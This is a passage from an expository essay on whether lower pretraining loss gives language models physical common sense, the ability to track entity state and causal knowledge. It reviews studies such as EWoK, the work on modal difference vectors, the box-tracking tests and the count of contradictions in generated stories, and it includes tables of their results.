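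These studies show that some abilities are predictable, but they give weaker support to the idea that falling loss produces them. Hu's forecasts relied mostly on earlier accuracies rather than losses. Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on composite tasks would change during training, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average, but they used the model's accuracy on similar tasks at the same point in training, so they were not forecasting. All of these predictions concern existing tests, and nobody has shown how to list the abilities that a further drop in loss will bring.

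Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions before running experiments. The Marin team did this for Delphi's loss. To do the same for an ability, a team would have to name the task, the scoring rule and the loss at which it expects success. Given Zhao's results, the team should also state what share of runs it expects will succeed.

They also worry that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in a language model, a problem that better forecasts would not solve. For example, the Qwen2.5 models' sudden gains on a general knowledge exam came largely from learning to answer in the right format.

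### What a smooth loss curve can hide

A model can suddenly gain a rare ability, such as tracking whether a character is alive, while its loss curve stays smooth, because the ability barely changes the average loss. A sudden gain in something common would usually be visible in the curve. If a point of grammar matters at one token in ten, and the model's loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 1 bit, its average loss drops by 0.1 bits per token, about as much as Chinchilla would have gained from ten times the computing power. That drop would be invisible only if the model became worse at something else at the same moment.

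If two rules make the same predictions everywhere in the training text, as they did for the questions about unicorns, a model can learn either one and reach the same loss. To find out when a model acquires a rare abstraction, researchers have to test for it directly at many checkpoints, preferably in several training runs.

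## Physical common sense and the ice cream case

Physical common sense is knowledge of how everyday things behave, for example that liquids pour, dropped cups fall and ice cream melts in a warm kitchen. Such facts affect what comes next in a text, which is premise 1 of the pretraining thesis, but writers seldom state them because they assume their readers know them. Someone who writes about putting ice cream in the freezer rarely adds that it froze.

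### What writers leave unsaid

Reporting bias is the difference between how often people write about something and how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that web pages may seldom describe grass as green because everyone knows it is. Another example, which it takes from a 2013 paper by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, is that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

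The bias can make even a perfect predictor of text look wrong about the world. Suppose that the freezer is broken in 1% of stories about freezers, and that writers mention the state of the food in half of those stories but in only 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 stories, 50 describe melted food and 99 describe frozen food. If a story gives no hint of whether the freezer works before the words "the food in the freezer was", a perfect predictor gives "melted" a probability of about 34%, even though only 1% of the freezers are broken.

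This predictor has no excess loss, because its task is to predict what people write. It must still predict "frozen" once the text has established that the freezer works, so the limit claim holds wherever the context determines the outcome.

Reporting bias also leaves a model with fewer sentences that directly describe what freezers do. But an unstated fact can affect the words a writer does use. A writer who doesn't mention that the ice cream froze may mention that it bent the spoon, and a model that represents the ice cream as hard will predict "bent" better.

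Researchers have tested how much reporting bias matters for colour, a simple physical property. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared language models' judgements of the colours of 521 common objects with people's, and concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had amplified the bias in earlier studies, but the very large ones overcame some forms of it without training on images.

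### Two contexts and two targets

EWoK, the test by Ivanova and colleagues that includes the item about Ali and the piano, covers 11 kinds of everyday knowledge. In another of its templates, a person has something made of fabric in one context and something liquid in the other, and the two targets are that the person can fold it and that the person can pour it. A model gets one point if it assigns each target a higher probability after the matching context than after the other one, and half a point if it does so for only one target, so guessing scores 50%.

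Comparing each target only with itself removes one effect of reporting bias, but models may still do badly if writers rarely state the connection between context and target.

The researchers wrote 880 templates and filled each with five different sets of names and objects. They then tested 20 open models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and 1,262 people. People scored 95.1% overall. The best model, a version of Falcon-40B fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 80.1%, and the best model without such fine-tuning scored 78.4%. The table gives the results for one social domain and the six domains closest to physical common sense:

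| Domain | Example of what it tests | Model average (%) | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude is insulting | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Material dynamics | Liquids pour, fabric folds | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Physical dynamics | A rolling object rotates | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves towards the ground | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
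| Material properties | You can see through transparent things | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 |
| Physical relations | The bigger object takes up more space | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, B is right of A | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

The best model nearly matched people on material dynamics, which is probably the domain most like the ice cream case. This is encouraging, but the close association between the words "liquid" and "pour" could have helped the model. The models did worst on spatial relations, where "left" and "right" both fit almost any sentence and the correct choice depends only on how the objects are arranged.

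Larger models generally did better, but not by much. Llama 3 scored 74.6% with 8 billion parameters and 77.5% with 70 billion, so a nearly ninefold increase in size closed only about a seventh of the gap between the smaller model and people. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may score considerably higher.

One of the smaller models, phi-1.5, scored the 92% on physical dynamics, which was higher than the human score. Ivanova and colleagues suggest this may be because of its unusual training, which relied heavily on text generated by other language models. Perhaps such text states obvious facts more often than human writing does. But this domain has only 75 items, and the study didn't test that explanation.

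People's scores are not a perfect standard either. When participants were told that a bakery was north of Chao and that Chao turned around, they often wrongly accepted that the bakery was now to the south.

### How much surface features explain

To see how word association relates to these scores, the researchers built a simple method that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear among similar words. The method adds up the lists for the words in each sentence, then chooses the context whose total is most similar to the target's. It scored only 39%, presumably because it cannot distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order. But the language models, unlike people, tended to do better on the domains and versions of the test where this method did better.

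The models also did worse on longer items and, after controlling for domain, better on items with more common words. Even replacing names and objects, which should not change the answer, made one model's score (phi-2) vary from 69.6% to 77.1%, while people's scores stayed between 94.2% and 95.7%. The differences between domains remained after adjusting for all these features, so the models were not responding only to length and word frequency.

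Almost all the models did worse when prompted to rate how much sense each combination made than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned. MPT-7B, which scored 73% by probability, gave the right combinations strictly higher ratings only 2% of the time, because it usually gave every combination the same rating. A poor answer to a question about physics is therefore weak evidence about what a model learned from predicting text.

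### Impossible and unlikely events

Another way to test knowledge of the world is to compare the probabilities of whole sentences. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They tested five models, of which the largest had 30 billion parameters, and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence. (Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, predict missing words from the text on both sides, so the researchers used a variant of this score for them.)

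When one event in a pair was possible and the other impossible, the models scored the possible event higher in 93% to 98% of pairs, and people always rated it as more plausible. The models did worse when both events were possible but one was less likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They were right in 74% to 84% of these pairs, and people in 95%. In a wider set of models, even the smallest did well on impossible events, while accuracy on unlikely ones rose steadily with model size.

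Kauf and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the impossible sentences break a restriction on the verb. Only a person or an organisation can buy something, and a model can learn this from the kinds of nouns that come before "bought". Second, reporting bias may explain the rest, because impossible events hardly ever appear in text, whereas people write about unlikely events disproportionately often. A high score on the laptop pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model knows physics.

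The study also found that a sentence's probability depends heavily on which words it contains. The scores of the original and reversed sentences correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence, while people's ratings of them had a slightly negative correlation. The effect of word choice matters little when comparing two sentences made of the same words. But it means that no probability threshold separates possible events from impossible ones, since an impossible sentence with common words can be more probable than a sensible sentence with rare ones.

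### When the impossible word fits the topic

In Kauf's laptop pairs, the possible event is also a typical one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated possibility from typicality by completing sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" with five different words. "Doctor" and "patient" are both possible and related to the topic, but "doctor" is typical and "patient" is unusual. "Guest" is possible but unrelated. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible, and only "medication" is related.

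The table shows how often each of three models gave the possible sentence a higher probability, across 154 English pairs of each type. None of these models has had post-training.

| Possible word / impossible word | Pythia, 14 million parameters (%) | Pythia, 12 billion (%) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | 75.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| doctor / medication | 60.6 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
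| patient / stamp | 74.2 | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| guest / stamp | 56.1 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| patient / medication | 56.1 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| guest / medication | 29.7 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

On the last comparison, every model in the study scored below 50% in English, and none scored above 50% in Mandarin. The larger Pythia model's score fell from 46% before training to 29% at the end, while its accuracy on "doctor" and "medication" rose from 43% to 92%. Michaelov and colleagues don't report losses, but a model's loss falls a lot between the start and end of pretraining. As this model's loss fell, it became much better at predicting typical events but also more likely to prefer an impossible word that fits the topic.

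This agrees with Kauf's results more than it seems. Both studies find that models distinguish typical events from impossible ones very well. The failures appear when the possible event is unusual and the surface cue favours the impossible one. Michaelov and colleagues also note that people use relatedness as a cue. In an experiment they cite, participants read about someone waiting at an art museum "in a long …". "Painting" and "toothbrush" are equally impossible endings, but participants' language processing predicted "painting" more strongly.

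A perfect predictor of text might not pass this test either. People hardly ever write that a guest or a medication discovered a cure, and when they write it about a medication, they may mean it figuratively. A sentence about an impossible event may therefore be more common than one about a possible event. The result still shows that the models' probabilities depend strongly on relatedness and that more training doesn't remove this dependence, but it doesn't measure their excess loss. Correcting the ranking would barely lower the average loss, because such sentences are so rare.

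The sentences also violate rules about living things rather than laws of physics. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Jones and others in 2022, that is closer to the ice cream case. In one of its stories, Marissa is camping without a pillow and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are unusual but would work, and water would not. BERT and RoBERTa didn't consistently give words like "leaves" a higher probability than words like "water", but GPT-3 did on average. The study reports only averages, so we don't know how many stories GPT-3 got right.

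### A cake in a freezer and a drink chilled with fire

If sentence probability mixes physical possibility with word frequency and relatedness, a model may encode possibility more clearly than its probabilities suggest. Lepori and colleagues looked for this information in the activations. They used a set of sentences written by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, which vary one detail of an event. For example, someone might chill a drink using:

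- ice, which is probable
- snow, which is improbable
- fire, which is impossible
- yesterday, which is inconceivable because the sentence makes no sense in any world

Another impossible event is baking a cake inside a freezer. Hu and her colleagues estimated that sentences of all four kinds appear about equally often in text, so frequency alone is less likely to distinguish them.

To distinguish probable from impossible events, Lepori and colleagues ran a model on both sentences of each pair and saved one layer's activations at the final full stop. They subtracted the activations for the impossible sentence, r₋, from those for the probable one, r₊, and averaged the results over n pairs:

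v = (1/n) · Σ (r₊ − r₋)

The result, v, is a modal difference vector, which points from impossible towards probable in the model's activations. To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers took the dot product of each sentence's activations with v and labeled the sentence with the higher score as the probable one. They calculated a separate vector for each pair of categories and chose which layer's activations to use by testing on sentence pairs left out of the average.

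A vector calculated this way might distinguish only the kinds of sentence used to calculate it. To check, the researchers tested the vectors on three other datasets, including Kauf's sentences, those behind Michaelov's English test, and biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors classified pairs at least as well as sentence probability for every combination of categories. They were also reliable on Michaelov's difficult pairs, where probability systematically favoured the wrong sentence.

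In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors did much worse, and probability sometimes did better. But four of those six models were versions of GPT-2, which are older than the rest, so the gap may reflect their training as well as their size.

The difference between the two measures is easiest to see in graded examples. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's judgements of whether events are possible, using either the difference vectors or the sentence probabilities from Gemma-2-9B. They then predicted the share of people who would call each event possible, leaving that event out of the fit:

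| Someone is about to … | From difference vectors (%) | From sentence probability (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because they give three numbers for each sentence and probability gives only one. But three numbers taken from random directions, or from the directions in which activations vary most, didn't work as well as the three from the vectors.

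### From nonsense to improbability

OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, acquired these distinctions one at a time during training. Its activations first separated inconceivable events from the other three kinds, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in the same order from smaller to larger models and from earlier to later layers.

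The last distinction to emerge is between chilling a drink with snow, which is improbable, and chilling it with fire, which is impossible. Both are unusual, so a model cannot tell them apart by recognising what usually happens. This ordering fits Branwen's account of what models learn as their loss falls. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

Hu and her colleagues had already found the same order in sentence probabilities during training, so the outputs carry part of this information. But they saw no substantial change in the probabilities with model size, while the distinctions in the activations became clearer in larger models.

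### Does the model use the distinction?

Like an accurate probe, an accurate difference vector may capture information that the model does not use. Lepori and colleagues ran a preliminary check of whether models use it. They added a difference vector, multiplied by five, to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models continued 30 sentence openings. Gemma normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". When the researchers pushed the activations towards impossible events, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake".

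The researchers also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the new continuations. This probability fell steadily as they pushed towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. This suggests that the vectors affect what the models write, but the experiment compared them only with no intervention, and a large push in almost any direction might make the text stranger. Some continuations also fell into the wrong category. When pushed towards impossible events, Gemma wrote about someone measuring furniture with a laser, which is possible.

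Evidence of an abstraction would require a narrower effect that changed predictions about freezers without making unrelated sentences odd. Lepori and colleagues also found that the vector between improbable and impossible correlated with several human ratings, including how likely, imaginable and grammatical a sentence seemed. The vector may therefore represent general oddness rather than anything about heat.

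Still, the classification results show that a model can encode a distinction that is not clear from its sentence probabilities. The timing of the measurements may help explain this. A sentence's probability comes from predictions the model makes before it processes each word. The activations at the full stop come after the whole sentence, when the model can use the distinction to predict what follows. After a sentence about a cake baked in a freezer, for example, the text is more likely to be a joke, a fantasy or a story about a mistake.

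If models learn the distinction for this reason, it lowers the loss on later sentences, but the effect is small and mixed with the effects of everything else that helps predict them. The loss also doesn't measure what a model has encoded but does not use, so two models could have the same loss even if only one clearly separates the drink chilled with snow from the drink chilled with fire.

### Physical benchmarks and falling loss

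The evidence linking HellaSwag and PIQA to loss is more direct because researchers have tested many models on both. For PIQA, which is about using objects and materials, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the link depends on the training corpus. Du and colleagues found a very close link for HellaSwag, but its wrong answers are usually physically possible. In an item that Michaelov and colleagues quote, a woman tries to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again, but she could also get into a bath with it, which is one of the wrong answers. HellaSwag scores could therefore rise as loss falls because models learn what typically happens, even if they don't get better at recognising what cannot happen.

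A more direct test of the ice cream example would plot loss against performance on pairs where typicality doesn't help, such as snow and fire or the sweater filled with leaves or water. Researchers could do this with the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia. Michaelov and Lepori have already shown how the relevant distinctions change with training steps. Adding each checkpoint's loss would show whether models get better at telling possible events from impossible ones as loss falls, or only at telling typical events from atypical ones.

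## Tracking whether a character is alive

Branwen's other everyday example in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a character who dies and should stay dead. To get this right, a model has to detect that the text reports a death, retain that information over pages of other events, and apply it to later sentences about the character. If a character called Anna dies, her name may remain as likely to appear as before, because people may mourn her or read her will, but the text becomes much less likely to say that she answers a question or pours the tea.

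A surface cue covers most cases: if the word "died" has appeared with a character's name, treat the character as dead. It fails in stories like these:

| What the text reports | Is Anna alive at this point? | What the word "died" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Anna died in the winter | no | dead |
| Her family buried Anna on a Tuesday | no | nothing |
| Anna nearly died in the winter | yes | dead |
| A telegram says that Anna died, but she sent it herself | yes | dead |
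| Anna died, and the next chapter takes place ten years earlier | yes, during that chapter | dead |
| Anna died, and her ghost comes down to breakfast | no, but she can talk | dead and silent |

The feigned death requires a model to separate what is true from what the characters believe. The police inspector should speak of Anna in the past tense while the narrator describes her buying a train ticket. In the flashback, whether Anna is alive depends on when the scene takes place, and she is dead again once the flashback ends. The ghost is still dead, so nobody can poison her, but some of the usual consequences of death no longer apply.

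There seems to be no published test of whether language models track who is alive. The closest studies are about liquids, keys and boxes. These objects change state more often than a character does, but the texts report the changes in order and without deception.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of changing states inside BART and T5, two models pretrained to restore damaged text. In one example, a chest contains only a key, and then "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions this. Stories often report deaths in the same indirect way, for example by saying that nobody survived the shipwreck.

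The researchers used instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and transcripts of a simple text adventure game. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then trained probes to label statements such as "the chest contains the key" as true, false or unknown. The table shows how often a probe labelled every statement about an object correctly:

| Model | Beakers (%) | Text game (%) |
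|---|---|---|
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Best model with fine-tuning only | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| No model, assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 |

Most of the accuracy on beakers therefore comes from cases where nothing has changed. The probes recovered the contents of every beaker only 8% of the time for BART and 14% for T5. But models fine-tuned without pretraining did no better than assuming that nothing changes, so BART and T5 learned what they did about changes in the beakers largely from pretraining on other text.

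The researchers also edited the activations, which changed the models' output predictably. The models were therefore using at least some of this information.

BART and T5 encode each word using the whole passage, including the words after it. The probe could therefore read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the sentence that first mentions the beaker. GPT-style models can't store that information there, because their activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it.

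### Seven boxes and the effect of code

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a stricter test. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then reports up to 12 changes, such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2". The model has to state what each box contains at the end. If nothing has happened to a box, the model can copy the answer from the list, so the researchers score those boxes separately. In a later study, Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the correct contents for 98% of the unchanged boxes and only 4% of the others.

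GPT-3.5 could do the task to some extent, but GPT-3 could not. Kim and Schuster concluded that pretraining on text alone does not bring out the ability. They suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned it from code, but OpenAI had published too little about the model's training data for them to check.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this by comparing open models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but barely helped the smallest Llama 2 model or Google's Gemma. Further training on mathematics made little difference. For example, it raised a 34-billion-parameter model's score on changed boxes from 45.5% to 47.9%. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama fine-tuned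 to follow instructions, scored 64.9%.

Training on code may help models track state because programs depend on it so often. If one line sets x to 3 and the next adds 1, what the program prints later depends on the new value. Kim and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this dependence gives a stronger training signal than ordinary prose. Tracking state can reduce loss much more in a program than in a novel, where it rarely matters.

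This suggests that the training data matter as well as the loss, which agrees with what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for other abilities. The experiment can't fully separate their effects, because the models with extra code had also trained for longer and the study doesn't compare their losses. Still, the 500 billion tokens of code added to Llama 2 probably did little to improve its predictions of novels. If so, a model can become better at tracking objects in English sentences without a large drop in its loss on stories.

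### Short stories instead of boxes

The boxes task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to understanding stories, since most people would need pen and paper to do it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaces it with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The paper compares the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later takes the object from the correct place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place.

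Guessing would score 50%. The Pythia models' scores rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People who read for at most 40 seconds before choosing between two answers scored 79.3%, about the same as the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. That human average leaves out participants who scored below 50%, so the true average is probably lower. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes.

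All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and larger ones generally have lower loss, so these results support the correlational claim. But in the OLMo 2 family, the base model with 32 billion parameters did worse than the one with 13 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that differences in its training are responsible.

Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores on direct questions about where an object was by up to 52 percentage points. It did not improve their scores on comparing continuations, and the smallest model's score on that test fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So the models seem to have learned to track objects in pretraining, and fine-tuning seems mainly to have helped them answer questions about where the objects were.

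When the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, or with things like "volcano" and "happiness", accuracy changed by no more than 3 points, so the models weren't simply relying on which objects people usually keep in boxes. But in the published examples, the correct answer is always the last container the story connects with the object. A model could pick that container without working out the order of events, and would then fail if the story ended with a flashback.

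These results show that a model can pass a tracking test after training on far less code than Code Llama was trained on. They don't settle whether code is necessary, because the Pile contains some. The same method would work for deaths. Researchers could compare the probability a model assigns to Anna opening the door after a story in which she dies and after one in which she recovers.

### Looking up the state when it matters

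A model can give the right answer without keeping a running record of every object. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama at the point where it was about to name the contents of one box. For objects mentioned in the text, probes predicted whether each was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other probes predicted which of the seven boxes held each object with less than 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant information only when listing a box's contents.

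In a story, this would mean that when Anna's name comes up again, the model works out whether she is alive from earlier sentences about her, rather than keeping a running record of who has died. This can work just as well for prediction if the model finds the right sentences and combines them correctly.

Code Llama did not always combine them correctly. When a text reports that someone has removed an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed, and this makes the object less likely in every box. The original task never exposes this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box and never returns. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new cases in which it should fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out. The second column gives a rough counterpart in fiction:

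| Boxes | A similar story | Code Llama, 13 billion (%) | Llama 3.1, 70 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and someone is told to remove it from Box 0 | A bomb destroys a house that Anna has already left | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | One of two characters called Anna dies | 56 | 27 |
| Someone removes the peach and then puts it in another box | Anna returns after everyone thought she was dead | 62 | 1 |

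The mark works much like the rule that a character is dead if "died" has appeared with her name. To confirm that the mark caused the errors, the researchers erased it from the activations. In Code Llama, this brought the object back in 66% of the failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to work out which event came later.

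The larger model handled the returning peach almost perfectly, so not all transformers have this problem. But it still made many mistakes in the other two cases.

### How models follow a shuffle

When each change depends on the result of the one before, a model can't just look up a single earlier sentence. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to follow the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements, and found that the models learned one of two methods.

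The first method combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them to the objects. Suppose that the objects start in the order ABC and the text reports four swaps:

1. Swap the first and second objects.
2. Swap the second and third.
3. Swap the first and second.
4. Swap the first and third.

The model can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rule, "move the first object to the end." At the same time, it can combine swaps 3 and 4 into "move the last object to the front." It doesn't need to know the current order to do either. In the next layer, it combines the two rules, which cancel out, so the final order is ABC again.

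Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements that the model has combined. If aₜ is the rearrangement at step t, then after l layers the activations at that step represent

aₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁ · … · aₜ

which covers the last 2ˡ rearrangements. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 rearrangements. The evidence for this method comes from probes, which could read the correct order for roughly exponentially longer sequences at deeper layers, and from interventions that replaced part of the activations.

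The second method first rules out half of the possible final orders. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can work out whether the total is odd or even without following the objects. It then uses a process like the first method to choose among the remaining orders.

Models that used the first method generally did better on longer sequences. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned, and about half of the GPT-2 models learned each one. The second method combines a shortcut with a systematic calculation, much as Othello-GPT seems to combine rough rules with a representation of the board. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the rearrangements one at a time. But they trained these models specifically on shuffles, so it is uncertain whether language models use either method for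 stories.

### What a fixed number of layers can track

The first method needs one more layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so twenty layers would be enough for about a million rearrangements. For any fixed number of layers, though, some sequences are too long.

For three objects, the final order depends on two running totals, one for whether the number of swaps is odd and one for how far the objects have rotated. A transformer can calculate both in a fixed number of layers because each layer can take in all earlier positions at once.

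For five objects, nobody knows a similar shortcut, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. Following five objects is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹, while a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. If such a transformer could follow five objects through sequences of any length, the two classes would be identical, which would be very surprising. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) also presents a theorem implying that longer chains of changes are harder for standard transformers. The paper tests this by extending the boxes task from 12 operations to 32.

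This limit doesn't apply to tracking whether one character is alive. If death is permanent, the model only has to check whether any earlier sentence reports Anna's death, and it can check them all at once. If she can come back to life, the model has to find the most recent report of her dying or returning. It can ignore the reports before that one, whereas the effect of a swap depends on all the earlier swaps. It is harder to recognise that a sentence about an empty lifeboat reports a death.

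A novelist could still make the problem hard. Suppose five spies keep exchanging code names, and then "Fox" dies. The reader has to follow every exchange to know who died, which is the same problem as following five objects through a shuffle.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If a model writes down who has which name after every exchange, it can work out each new list from the previous list and the latest exchange. The computation then grows with the length of the story. Tang and colleagues cite several studies that found that writing out steps makes up for a lack of layers. They suggest that it also helps in practice because the model's marks for removed objects weaken over long texts.

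In pretraining, however, the story contains no running list of the spies, so the model has to make each prediction without notes. If the complexity theorists are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could not predict every such story perfectly, however long it trained. The limit claim would still be true of a perfect predictor, but it would not apply to any such transformer. This limitation would hardly affect the loss on ordinary fiction.

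### Contradictions in long stories

Tracking one object through a few sentences is much easier than keeping a whole plot consistent. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether models could detect plot holes. Drożdż and Heilbron cite it as evidence that even models much larger than most of those they tested understand longer stories less well than people do.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, instead counted contradictions in stories that models wrote themselves. They gave 21 systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to search the results for contradictions. Some of the systems wrote much less than the prompts requested:

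| System | Average length (words) | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3,227 | 1.300 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 3.664 |

GPT-5's rate is roughly one detected contradiction in 90,000 words, about the length of a novel. Its stories were only a tenth as long, so the rate doesn't show that it could write a consistent novel. The total number of contradictions tended to rise with story length. *ConWriter* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping generated stories consistent, points out that the rate per word need not rise, because a longer story can spread a few errors over more words.

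The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. When the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the automatic checker found 55% of them, and about 88% of the errors it reported were real. If the checker performs equally well on natural errors, GPT-5's rate would be about 0.18 per 10,000 words. Two professional novelists checked the same stories and found only 17% of the planted errors. If people overlook this many contradictions, published fiction presumably contains some, and a perfect predictor of human writing would assign them some probability.

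None of the study's 19 error types specifically covers whether a character is alive. A dead character answering the door would have to fall under a broader type, such as a violation of causal logic. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do better.

The results can't show how contradictions depend on pretraining loss, because the systems also differ in post-training and story length. For example, Kimi-K2 contradicted itself more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, even though Kimi-K2's base version has a very low loss.

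Many of the errors seem to involve losing track of earlier information. When a character forgot or misremembered something, the contradiction came on average a quarter of the story after the original fact, or about 2,300 words later in a story of GPT-5's usual length. The researchers also measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of next-token predictions in two smaller Qwen3 models. Entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with contradictions than in the stories as a whole. This may reflect uncertainty about earlier events, but these passages may also contain more names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict in any text.

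## Causal structure

A model has to follow what a text reports to predict that Anna stays dead. Knowledge of causes also covers what would happen if somebody changed something. One variable causes another if setting the first changes the probabilities of the second. The causal structure of a system is the set of all such relations among its variables.

Suppose a freezer has a light that stays on as long as the freezer has power. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels:

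| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The light is off. Is the food still frozen? | Probably not |
| Intervention | Someone unscrews the bulb. Will the food melt? | No |
| Counterfactual | The power failed and the food melted. Would it have melted if the power had stayed on? | Probably not |

Records of lights and food are enough to answer the first question. The second also requires knowing that the power controls both the light and the temperature. The third requires starting from what actually happened and working out an alternative. Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y after seeing that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after someone has set X to x.

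### Different causes with the same loss

Let A and B each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree 80% of the time. Perhaps A causes B, or B causes A. A hidden variable C could also cause both, if A and B each match it about 89% of the time. In all three cases, a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on whichever variable comes first and 0.72 bits on the other:

−0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.72

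The cases differ only when someone intervenes:

| Causal structure | Loss per pair (bits) | P(A = 1) after seeing B = 1 | P(A = 1) after setting B to 1 | P(B = 1) after setting A to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 1.72 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B causes A | 1.72 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C causes both | 1.72 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model trained on such pairs could therefore reach zero excess loss without representing which variable is the cause, and more data of the same kind would not help. The causal hierarchy theorem extends this to larger systems by showing that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

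The limit claim is still true, but it has no consequences here because the direction of causation doesn't affect any prediction of these data. Similarly, Vafa's orbit model predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a machine learning system that only fits observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data can include interventions even if the learner receives it passively. A scientific article reports what happened when someone set a variable, so even a person or model that only reads the article receives data about an intervention. Programmers likewise describe what they changed in a program and what happened next.

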